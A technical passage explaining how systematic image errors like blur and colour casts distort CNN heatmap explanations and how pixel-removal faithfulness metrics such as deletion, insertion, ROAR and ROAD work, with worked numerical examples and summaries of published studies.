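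When someone already suspects a particular signal, comparing predictions is more direct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues note that pairs of images with and without a known artefact show its effect on the output. The spurious score works this way, and it identified the networks that relied on background blur without using a heatmap.

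## How systematic error changes the heatmap

You can usually see whether blur has changed which areas are highlighted by comparing two heatmaps of the same photograph, but tracking the change over thousands of photographs requires a number for each pair. In an earlier version of their paper, *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) used Pearson's correlation to measure how closely a heatmap agreed with the one from the clean image.

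### The correlation between two heatmaps

Let $H_i$ be the value of the clean heatmap at location $i$ and $H'_i$ the value of the biased one, and let $\bar H$ and $\bar H'$ be their means. The correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)(H'_i-\bar H')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (H'_i-\bar H')^2}}$$

It is 1 if the maps have the same shape and −1 if the hot places in one are the cold places in the other, and vice versa.

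Suppose the clean heatmap has four cells with the values (0, 0, 1, 3), and the biased one has (3, 1, 0, 0). Both means are 1, so the differences from the mean are (−1, −1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −1, −1). The products of the corresponding differences add up to −4, and the squared differences in each map add up to 6. The correlation is therefore −4/6, or about −0.67.

Real heatmaps rarely score this low because they have more cells. If each map has a single hot cell, in different places on a grid of $n$ cells, the correlation is $-1/(n-1)$. That is −0.33 on four cells, but only −0.02 on the 8 by 8 grid that Inception v3 normally has. A score near zero can therefore mean that all the heat has moved. A shift to the next cell scores the same as a shift to the opposite corner. Enlarging the maps to the size of the picture makes the shorter shift score slightly higher, because the patches of neighbouring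 cells then overlap.

The correlation also ignores the heatmap's strength. Doubling the clean map to (0, 0, 2, 6) leaves its correlation with the original at 1, and so does adding 5 to every cell. If blur reduced the evidence for "Fish" to a hundredth everywhere, clean-map agreement would still be perfect. If ReLU leaves a blank heatmap, the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

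Zhang and colleagues chose the correlation because it comes close to people's own judgements of whether two maps are alike, and because it treats missing heat and surplus heat evenly. As a check, they also computed a score from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats each heatmap as a distribution of heat that adds up to one:

$$1-\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P,\bar P)-\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P',\bar P),\qquad D_{KL}(P,\bar P)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{\bar P_i}$$

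Here $P$ and $P'$ are the two distributions and $\bar P$ is their average. With logarithms to base 2, the four-cell example scores 0, because no cell is hot in both maps, and the doubled map again scores 1. The two measures gave very similar results in the experiments. But neither measure detects a loss of strength, so their agreement does not rule one out.

Both formulas pair each location in one heatmap with the same location in the other. The clean image must therefore be taken from the same position as the biased one, with everything in the scene in the same place. If the fish moved between a blurred photograph and a sharp one taken a second later, the score would drop for reasons unrelated to blur.

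### Five simulation studies

Zhang and colleagues measured clean-map agreement in five simulation studies:

| Task | Pictures | Systematic error | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise 10 kinds of object | ImageNette, 13,395 photographs | blur | widths from 0 to 32 pixels |
| recognise 21 daily activities | NTCIR-12, 44,902 wearable-camera pictures | blur | widths from 0 to 32 pixels |
| write a caption | COCO, 123,287 photographs | blur | widths from 1 to 32 pixels |
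| recognise 21 daily activities | NTCIR-12 | colour cast | 5400 kelvin below neutral to 5400 above |
| label outdoor conditions | scenes from fixed cameras | day to night | mixing ratio from 0 to 1 |

The model for objects and activities was an Inception v3 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with only its last two blocks of layers retrained. The captioning model connected Inception v3 to a network that produces a sentence word by word. One label in the outdoor study is uncertain because the main text lists "Foggy" where the appendix has "Cloudy".

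The ordinary network in each study trained only on clean images. Zhang and colleagues compared it with fine-tuned networks, which trained further on biased images with correct labels but no guidance about where the evidence should be. Some trained at a single bias level, and another trained on a random mixture of levels.

The study scored predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of pictures given a label that belong to it, and recall is the share of pictures belonging to a label that receive it. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. The ordinary network reached exactly 1 on clean ImageNette pictures, but this is less impressive because it had already been trained on ImageNet, the larger collection that includes ImageNette. Its heatmaps for clean pictures therefore come from unusually favourable conditions.

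### Agreement falls as blur increases

In all three blur studies, the ordinary network's agreement with its own clean heatmaps fell as the blur widened. The 2020 version of the paper plots the scores and tabulates how much higher the other networks scored, as a percentage. These percentages put a ceiling on the ordinary network's results. At a blur width of 32, a network trained to keep its clean heatmaps had 229% higher agreement on the activity pictures. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the ordinary network's average was at most 1/3.29, or 0.30. The same calculation gives these ceilings for the other cases:

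| Task | Width 8 | Width 16 | Width 24 | Width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| activities | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| captions | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The actual averages were lower. The same reasoning gives upper limits on the area under the precision-recall curve. At a width of 32, the ordinary network scored at most 0.67 on objects and 0.25 on activities, so its labels got worse along with its heatmaps.

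The heatmaps changed more for activities than for objects. In one picture labelled "Biking", the handlebars faded from the heatmap as the blur increased. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger number of classes may explain the difference, and that the ordinary network may have relied too much on fine detail. They repeated the activity study with VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception, and agreement fell with blur in all three, though the three newer networks did much better than VGG16. Agreement was also higher for more confident predictions, except in the caption study.

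For captioning, the ordinary network's agreement was at most 0.59 even at a blur width of 1 pixel, which is barely visible in a picture 1000 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues suggest that captioning is a harder task, so its heatmaps were already inaccurate. The choice of target may also have contributed. In the other studies the class stays fixed, but a caption heatmap explains the average of the numerical vectors that represent the words in the predicted caption. If slight blur changes "a man rides a horse" to "people watch a horse", the heatmap has a new target and would change even if the feature maps hardly did.

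### Orange, blue and night

Colour casts changed the heatmaps less than blur did. Orange casts lowered both agreement and performance more than blue ones, although the colour temperatures tested extended equally far on both sides of the neutral 6600 kelvin.

Equal steps in kelvin, however, are not equal changes of colour. The strongest orange cast corresponds to 1200 kelvin, redder than candlelight, and the strongest blue one to 12,000 kelvin. Photographers compare colour temperatures by their reciprocals, usually one million divided by the temperature, because equal differences on that scale look more nearly equal. The neutral point is then 152, the strongest orange 833 and the strongest blue 83, so the orange shift is about ten times as large as the blue one. A glowing body at 1200 kelvin also gives off hardly any blue light, so a cast of that colour almost empties the picture's blue channel.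 The gap between the two directions is therefore weak evidence about whether networks are more sensitive to orange. The fairest comparison in this series is between the weakest orange cast, a shift of 57 on the reciprocal scale, and the strongest blue one, a shift of 68.

Fine-tuning on colour casts had an odd result. The table gives the change relative to the ordinary network at the same level:

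| Shift from 6600 kelvin | −5400 | −3600 | −1800 | 0 | +1800 | +3600 | +5400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| performance, mixed levels | +1% | 0% | −1% | −1% | −1% | −1% | −1% |
| agreement, mixed levels | −5% | −8% | −13% | −16% | −14% | −13% | −12% |
| agreement, single level | −8% | −10% | −13% | 0% | −13% | −13% | −12% |

Training on casts hardly changed performance but lowered agreement almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues infer that the biased images were too similar to the clean ones for the network to learn anything useful from them, but the training still made its explanations worse.

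The column for clean pictures suggests instead that fine-tuning itself changes the heatmap. The reference for these pictures is the ordinary network's own heatmap, so that network's agreement is 1, and a loss of 16% means that the network fine-tuned on mixed levels scored about 0.84. These pictures had no cast, so the whole loss, the largest in the row, came from the change of network. Many combinations of features can produce the same labels, and fine-tuning rewards only correct labels, so the network can come to rely on different features without becoming less accurate. Comparing the fine-tuned network's heatmap for each biased picture with its own heatmap for the clean version would show whether casts still disturb that network.

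Fine-tuning had more to correct when images were blurred. On activity pictures with a blur width of 32, the network fine-tuned on mixed blur levels performed 140% better than the ordinary one, but its heatmap agreement was only 44% higher. On clean activity pictures, its performance was 10% lower and its heatmap agreement was about 0.75. For the blurred photograph of the man and the fish, the fine-tuned network correctly predicted "Fish", while the ordinary one predicted "Dog". However, the fine-tuned network's heatmap still missed the fish and looked like the ordinary network's heatmap for "Dog". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network found the right label for the wrong reason.

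In the day-to-night study, too, they report that the heatmaps remained distorted after fine-tuning.

### From a lost edge to a moved heatmap

Blur removes fine patterns first. If stripes repeat every $\lambda$ pixels, a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies their contrast by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

At a blur width of 8 pixels, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 64 pixels keep 73%. At a width of 32, the 64-pixel stripes also fall below 1%, and stripes must repeat about every 256 pixels to keep 73%. As the blur increases, the scales and fins of a fish therefore disappear long before the outline of the man holding it.

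The effect of blur also depends on the size of the picture the network receives. Inception v3 normally takes pictures 299 pixels wide. If a picture 1000 pixels wide is shrunk to that size, a blur width of 8 pixels becomes about 2.4, and the shrinking also removes much of the finest detail. This may be why the weakest blur had little effect on object recognition, where fine-tuning improved performance by less than 1%.

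The lost detail changes the filters' responses. For example, a filter that subtracts the pixel on its left from the pixel on its right gives 100 at a sharp edge where brightness jumps from 0 to 100. It gives about 10 at a blur width of 8 and about 2.5 at 32. Most filters also add a learned constant before ReLU. With a constant of −5, the three responses after ReLU are 95, about 5 and 0, so the moderate blur weakens the edge in the feature map and the strong blur removes it.

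A colour cast can create filter responses as well as remove them. A filter that subtracts blue from red gives 0 on a grey wall with RGB values (200, 200, 200). If a cast halves the blue, the same filter gives 100 over the whole wall.

When a day photograph and a night photograph are blended, the first layer's response before ReLU is the same blend of its responses to each photograph. If the edge of a sunlit shadow produces a response of 100 only in the day photograph, and a street lamp produces 80 only in the night photograph, an equal blend produces 50 for the shadow edge and 40 for the lamp. The later layers then process a combination of features that no single photograph would contain.

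These changes pass through the layers to the last feature maps, from which the heatmap is computed. Suppose the clean CAM for "Fish" is 8 on the fish, 2 on the man and 0 on the background. Blur removes the features of scales and fins, so the value on the fish drops to 1, while the value on the man stays at 2. After rescaling, the man is the brightest region, so the heatmap appears to have moved to him even though his contribution has not grown. The correlation between the clean and blurred maps is 0.24.

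The heatmap in this example is faithful to the model. The network relies on the man more than on the fish because little else is left. The class score has fallen from 3.3 to 1, but rescaling hides this.

As the score for "Fish" falls, another class may overtake it. Keeping the class fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did for classification, stops the heatmap from switching to the new label. However, the other classes still affect the heatmap if the software differentiates probabilities.

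### How other classes can reshape the heatmap

Averaging the gradients cannot distort a heatmap taken from the layer that feeds a network's global pooling. This holds even if several dense layers follow the pooling, although ReLUs between them can make a feature map's weight depend on the image. The standard Inception v3 has only one dense layer after the pooling, so when the gradients are those of the class score, only a change in the feature maps can change the heatmap.

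However, the printed formula uses the gradient of the probability $p_c$, and the caption of the network diagram is consistent with it. The inverted colour formula suggests that the code may differ from the text. The analysis that follows assumes that the code matches the text, and it is derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

With pooling, one dense layer and gradients of the probability, the weight of feature map $k$ is

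$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{p_c}{Z}\Big(w^c_k-\sum_j p_j\,w^j_k\Big)$$

The sum includes class $c$ itself. Separating it from the other classes $d$ shows what determines the shape of the heatmap:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{Z}\Big(w^c_k-\sum_{d\ne c}q_d\,w^d_k\Big),\qquad q_d=\frac{p_d}{1-p_c}$$

The factor in front is the same for all feature maps, so rescaling removes it. This leaves the CAM for class $c$ minus a weighted average of the other classes' CAMs, where the weight $q_d$ is class $d$'s share of the probability not assigned to $c$. With two classes, the other class always has a share of 1, so a change in confidence cannot alter the heatmap's shape. With three or more, the shape changes whenever that probability is divided differently among the other classes.

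This example uses three classes and a picture with three equal regions. The table lists what each region contributes to each class. The blur affects only the background, which contributes nothing to "Fish" before or after blurring.

| Class | Fish region | Man | Background, clean | Background, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dog" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "French horn" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

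Each class score is the mean over the three regions. "Fish" scores 2.33 in both pictures and has a probability of 51%. In the clean picture, "French horn" has 36% and "Dog" 13%. In the blurred picture, these two figures change places. The rescaled heatmaps for "Fish" are then as follows:

| Gradient of | Picture | Fish region | Man | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class score | clean | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
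| class score | blurred | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| probability | clean | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| probability | blurred | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |

The systematic error does not change the heatmap for the class score, but it moves the peak of the heatmap for the probability from the fish to the man and lowers that heatmap's agreement with the clean map to 0.57. The man supports "French horn" as much as "Fish", so he has little effect on the probability of "Fish" while "French horn" is the main competing class. He does not support "Dog" at all, so he becomes the best evidence for "Fish" once "Dog" is the main competing class.

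Such a heatmap can correctly show the difference between classes. But a user who reads it as a map of the evidence for "Fish" would wrongly conclude that the network had started relying on the man. The effect can occur even when the network is 99.9% certain, because the heatmap's shape depends on how the remaining 0.1% of probability is divided among the other classes.

The studies had 10 object classes and 21 activities, so the runner-up could easily change as blur increases. How much of the measured deviation came from such changes is unknown. Recomputing the heatmaps from class scores, for the same networks and pictures, would separate this part of the deviation from the part caused by changes in the evidence for the class.

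### Heatmaps under other distortions

Heatmaps also shift when the method uses no gradients of probabilities. *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a study of ways to repair networks, computed CAMs directly from the final-layer weights of ResNets. It tested 15 kinds of distortion, including weather, brightness and compression, which *Debiased-CAM* covered only in pilot tests. The ordinary networks' heatmaps concentrated on the parts that distinguish the class when the pictures were clean, but shifted or fragmented when they were distorted.

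With this method, neither gradient averaging nor the softmax can have caused the shifts, so the feature maps must have changed. The eight published examples illustrate the shifts but not how often they occur. The researchers also report that the misalignment correlates strongly with the loss of accuracy. This correlation is expected even if neither causes the other, because the heatmap and the class scores come from the same feature maps.

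### Texture and shape

Blur should disturb a network more if it relies mainly on fine texture than if it relies on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance on shape versus texture with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with an elephant's skin. Adults go by shape in about 96% of their decisions, while most networks do so in only 20% to 40%.

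Lu and colleagues trained networks on pictures that started out blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, and gradually became normal, to imitate the development of human sight up to the age of 25. They then varied the ingredients for a ResNet-50:

| What developed during training | Decisions by shape |
|---|---|
| nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| sharpness | 41% |
| sharpness and colour | 44% |
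| contrast | 73% |
| sharpness, colour and contrast | 85% |

Blurred training pictures alone made little difference. Lu and colleagues explain the large effect of contrast by showing that high-contrast coarse patterns mostly trace an object's overall structure, while low-contrast ones carry texture. This fits the finding that fine-tuning on blurred pictures restored labels more than heatmaps, since a network can adapt to blur without basing its decisions on the object's shape. However, each row comes from a single trained network, so the small differences may be due to chance.

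In this study's Grad-CAM heatmaps, the shape-based network's important patches lay across the object's shape after the full training, while the ordinary network's were small or scattered over the background. This supports the idea that ordinary networks depend on details that blur destroys. However, the heatmaps were for sharp pictures with conflicting cues, so they do not measure how far the shape-based network's heatmaps would move under blur.

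### Explanations by concept

Explanations without a heatmap can change just as drastically. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of concepts that people can inspect, then computes the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. DCBM takes its concepts from groups of similar image crops, while LF-CBM and PCBM start from the concepts' names.

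All three models use the same image encoder, CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. The encoder is a transformer, so the results do not apply directly to convolutional networks. The researchers trained the remaining parts of each model on clean pictures and ran every test picture through each model twice, once clean and once distorted. They used ten distortions at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over the ten distortions at the highest level. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

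| Model | Pictures | Cosine similarity of embeddings | Top concept changed | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | ImageNet | 0.72 | 91% | 70% | 27% |
| LF-CBM | ImageNet | 0.72 | 83% | 75% | 35% |
| PCBM | ImageNet | 0.72 | 82% | 72% | 32% |
| DCBM | CUB | 0.73 | 100% | 76% | 16% |
| LF-CBM | CUB | 0.73 | 94% | 75% | 23% |
| PCBM | CUB | 0.73 | 89% | 78% | 29% |

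Zhang, Prasse and colleagues conclude that distortion largely preserves the embedding's direction and causes harm by reordering the concepts. But a cosine similarity of 0.72 is an angle of 44 degrees, and CLIP tends to give even unrelated pictures fairly similar embeddings, so distortion may change the embedding more than it seems to.

Some reordering of concepts is unavoidable when the label changes, but much of it occurred when the label was correct. With DCBM on ImageNet, the top concept stayed the same for only 9% of the distorted pictures, while the label was correct for 27%. So at least 18% of the pictures, or two thirds of those labelled correctly, had a new top concept. These pictures resemble the blurred photograph that keeps the label "Fish" while its heatmap moves to the man.

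In DCBM, standardisation greatly magnifies small changes. The model's 2,048 concept scores are nearly equal, and before computing the label it divides each one by its typical spread on clean pictures. In a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, randomly deleting pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The typical spread was only 0.00003, so the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the label changed to "American egret". Monitoring the sum of the unstandardised scores would not have detected this, because they always add up to 1. The other two models do not standardise nearly equal scores in this way, and their concepts changed somewhat less often.

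This standardisation is part of the model's computation, unlike the rescaling of a heatmap. The label depends on the standardised scores, so a reordered list of these scores still describes what the model used at that stage. The same list would count as a failure if clean-map agreement were applied to concepts.

Only some of the ten distortions are systematic errors. Gaussian noise, which is random, reduced accuracy the most, to between 5% and 9% on ImageNet. Fog was the mildest distortion for DCBM on the bird photographs. The averages in the table therefore do not measure the separate effect of blur or a colour cast.

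Distortion changed some concepts' scores more than others. For each concept, the researchers averaged the absolute change in its score over the pictures, distortion types and levels. In DCBM, this average was about 0.05 for most concepts and about 0.12 for the most sensitive ones. The stable concepts came from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the sensitive ones came from small, thin, low-resolution crops. This pattern would be expected if distortions destroy fine detail first.

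Removing the most sensitive concepts and retraining only the final step improved accuracy on moderately distorted pictures by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 on CUB. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. On clean pictures, pruning lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points for two of the models and by up to 1.6 for PCBM.

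## Testing a heatmap by removing pixels

A low correlation between two heatmaps shows that the heatmap has changed, but not whether the network is relying on different pixels. To find out, a researcher can hide the pixels the heatmap marks and run the network again. If the network relied on those pixels, its confidence should drop quickly.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores. The deletion score takes five steps:

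1. Enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image and rank the pixels from hottest to coldest.
2. Record the probability that the network gives the chosen class for the intact image.
3. Replace the hottest pixels with a fill-in, such as plain grey, and record the probability again.
4. Continue with the next hottest pixels until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels replaced, and take the area under the curve.

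Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill-in and restores the original pixels, again from hottest to coldest. A good heatmap has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. If $h_0,\dots,h_n$ are the recorded probabilities, the area is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

The table gives an invented example with five steps of 20% and the same fill-in for both tests.

| Share of pixels replaced or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
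|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletion, good heatmap | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| deletion, random heatmap | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| insertion, good heatmap | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| insertion, random heatmap | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Only the order of the pixels matters, so rescaling a heatmap does not affect its score. With the random heatmap, deleting 20% of the pixels leaves a random 80% visible, just as inserting 80% does. Its insertion curve is its deletion curve in reverse, so the area is the same in both tests.

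This symmetry is a useful check on published scores. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, tested a small convolutional network on 200 pictures of hand signs. Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion and 0.888 on insertion, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for a random ranking, so it clearly did better than chance. The paper describes a blurred fill-in for both tests, but if both had used the same fill-in, the two random scores should have been about equal. The deletion test probably used a harsher fill-in, such as black.

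Petsiuk and colleagues used different fill-ins for deletion and insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because they found that blurring small regions did not work. A good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the coarse pattern that remains. For insertion they started from a heavily blurred image, because pixels restored to a plain background create sharp outlines. The network might classify an oval patch as a balloon, for example.

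### Images with holes

The main problem with the test is that networks do not normally train on pictures with grey holes, so their confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, whether or not the hidden pixels mattered. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that this effect often makes poor heatmaps look better than good ones.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact pictures classified only 0.5% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76.7% of the originals. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on altered pictures, it classified 63.5% correctly, so most of the information needed for the label was still there.

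#### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the 10% of pixels with the highest heatmap values in each, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. It repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. Because the new network has been trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy should mean that useful information has been removed.

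One test of removing inputs and retraining used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy correctly stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone, because those 12 inputs were uninformative.

This test requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of estimating importance at five levels of removal on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 training runs. The basic heatmap methods did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy heatmaps, clearly beat it.

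Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network is not the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose the original network recognised a tench by the fish, and its heatmaps correctly marked the fish. With the fish hidden, the new network can learn to recognise the angler's fingers instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct heatmaps score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant information. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping it will drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

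#### Fill-ins that are harder to notice

Retraining has another flaw, which is that the shape of the holes can reveal the label. If a heatmap method marks the outline of a fish, removing those pixels leaves a fish-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognize. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on small photographs in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network on only the outlines of the holes, and for one heatmap method it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

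Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours average 90 and the diagonal ones 60, the missing pixel becomes 80. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on one another, so the computer solves them together. This fills a large hole with a smooth transition between the colours at its edges.

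Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods by removing the hottest pixels first, and again by removing the coldest first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the network, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill-in, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

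ROAD does not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed heatmaps before testing them. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the heatmap. Yet it improved the average score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the test and the kind of smoothing.

The reason seems to be the shape of the removed regions. When Song and colleagues hid half of each bird photograph, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the hidden pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% if they formed a single random rectangle. Both masks were chosen independently of the network. Smooth heatmaps produce compact holes, which remove more useful information than scattered ones. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are already smooth because they start as a coarse grid, which gives the method an advantage over pixel-level methods. Smoothing them further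 had no consistent effect.

### How the fill-in changes the ranking

Even a linear model shows why no fill-in is neutral. Suppose the score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.2 and weight 2. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, so A matters more. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B matters more. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) use this kind of model to show that the best heatmap method depends on the fill-in.

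When more than 15 heatmap methods were compared on a ResNet-50 using 11 ways of filling in the removed pixels, the deletion rankings changed greatly from one fill-in to another. The insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. The test therefore mostly rewarded heatmaps that quickly made the picture look normal again.

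Picard and colleagues found that the usual ways of filling in removed pixels involve a trade-off between removing information and keeping the picture familiar. Filling the hole with generated scenery does not solve this. If a network recognises a husky by the snow, a generator that replaces the hidden snow with new snow leaves the evidence in place. Picard and colleagues propose optimising a fill-in image for each network so that the network's last layer receives values close to zero. This achieved a better balance, though the optimisation may not find the best such image.

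*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) found a similar dependence on a MobileNet, a compact convolutional network. Replacing the hidden pixels with zeros favoured Grad-CAM over pixel-level methods, and blurring them instead removed that bias. The paper attributes Grad-CAM's lead to the zero filling rather than to better explanations.

### The breast MRI study

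In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of hiding parts of a breast scan: black, white, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which makes a transformer skip the hidden patches. They hid the scan in steps of 5%. They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and kept 116 for testing. The network was a vision transformer, so the exact figures do not carry over to convolutional networks.

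The table lists deletion areas for three of the heatmap methods and a random ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across layers.

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
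| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The test was useless when removed pixels were filled with black, because every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358. HiResCAM looked slightly worse than chance. The black and white values lay far outside the range of the scans, so filling almost any region with them disrupted the network. Attention masking clearly separated the same heatmaps from the random ranking. With it, the random ranking's insertion area was 0.505, close to its deletion area of 0.512, as the symmetry predicts.

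Grad-CAM also scored higher than HiResCAM on insertion, 0.637 to 0.583. The proof for HiResCAM does not cover transformers, so this result does not contradict it. In the malignant example the researchers show, Grad-CAM's highlights were more diffuse, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that this may raise its score.

Some attention-based heatmaps are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM's heatmap is specific to one. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from chance, so much of its advantage came from using class-specific heatmaps.

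They recommend masking attention in transformers and comparing class-specific and class-independent heatmaps separately. A convolutional network cannot skip masked patches, because its filters pass over every position, but their random ranking is just as useful for convolutional networks. If a test with a given fill-in cannot distinguish any heatmap from a random one, the test is little help in judging the heatmaps.

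### Ten metrics and one optimum

Deletion and insertion are two of many faithfulness metrics. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight of these metrics into three groups. The first group tests whether the heatmap's values predict the change in the network's output, the second whether hiding the marked pixels lowers the output, and the third whether the marked pixels are enough to keep it high. Deletion fits the second group and insertion the third. ROAR falls outside their framework because it changes the network.

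Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, looked for a single heatmap that is best on all such metrics. They wrote ten of the metrics in a common notation. Four measure the correlation between the total heat of a set of pixels and the effect of hiding that set. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the ranking of the pixels by heat. They proved that if a heatmap achieves the highest possible correlation for every choice of sets, it is optimal on all ten.

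The proof holds only if an optimal heatmap exists. It uses the fact that such a heatmap must give more total heat to whichever of two sets of pixels does more damage when removed. For many predictions, no heatmap can do this. In the earlier example of the blurred fish, hiding the man lowered the model's output by 25 percentage points and hiding the fish lowered it by 5, so the man must have more heat than the fish. But hiding the fish and the background lowered it by 60 points, while hiding the man and the background lowered it by only 30. The background is in both sets, so the fish must have more heat than the man. These requirements conflict, so this prediction has no optimal heatmap.

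Even when an optimal heatmap exists, it is optimal only for one fill-in and one way of measuring the effect. The theorem does not settle the choice that Picard and colleagues found so influential. It is also compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' proof that metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, because it does not determine how the metrics rank suboptimal heatmaps.

Guo and colleagues train a second network to approximate the optimal heatmap. It learns partly from existing heatmaps that score well on the ten metrics. In 12 tasks it had the best overall score on those metrics, which is good evidence that it learned to satisfy them. Once trained, it produces a heatmap without using the network it explains. This is fast but risky for biased images. If blur changes how the original network behaves, and the second network was never trained on blurred images, its heatmap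 may not reflect the change.

### Removing pixels from a biased image

None of these studies removed pixels from images that were already systematically biased, so the difficulties described here are inferred from how the test works rather than from experiments.

#### Fill-ins that remove too little

Replacing pixels with a blurred copy of the image hides less when the image is already blurred. In a clean image, a Gaussian fill-in with a width of 16 pixels removes 71% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 64 pixels. An image with a blur width of 32 pixels has already lost those stripes and retains mostly coarser patterns. For stripes that repeat every 256 pixels, the fill-in removes only 7% of the remaining contrast. This leaves nearly all the network's evidence in place, so even a perfect heatmap would have a flat deletion curve.

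ROAD's fill-in has the same weakness. Suppose a hole 16 pixels wide covers a sharp edge where brightness jumps from 0 to 100. Filling the hole with a smooth transition gives an error of up to 50. If the edge has a blur width of 32, the error is less than 1, apart from the added noise, so the fill-in restores the picture instead of hiding part of it. Larger holes or a constant colour would remove more, but a sharp-edged grey patch is even more conspicuous in a blurred picture than in a clean one.

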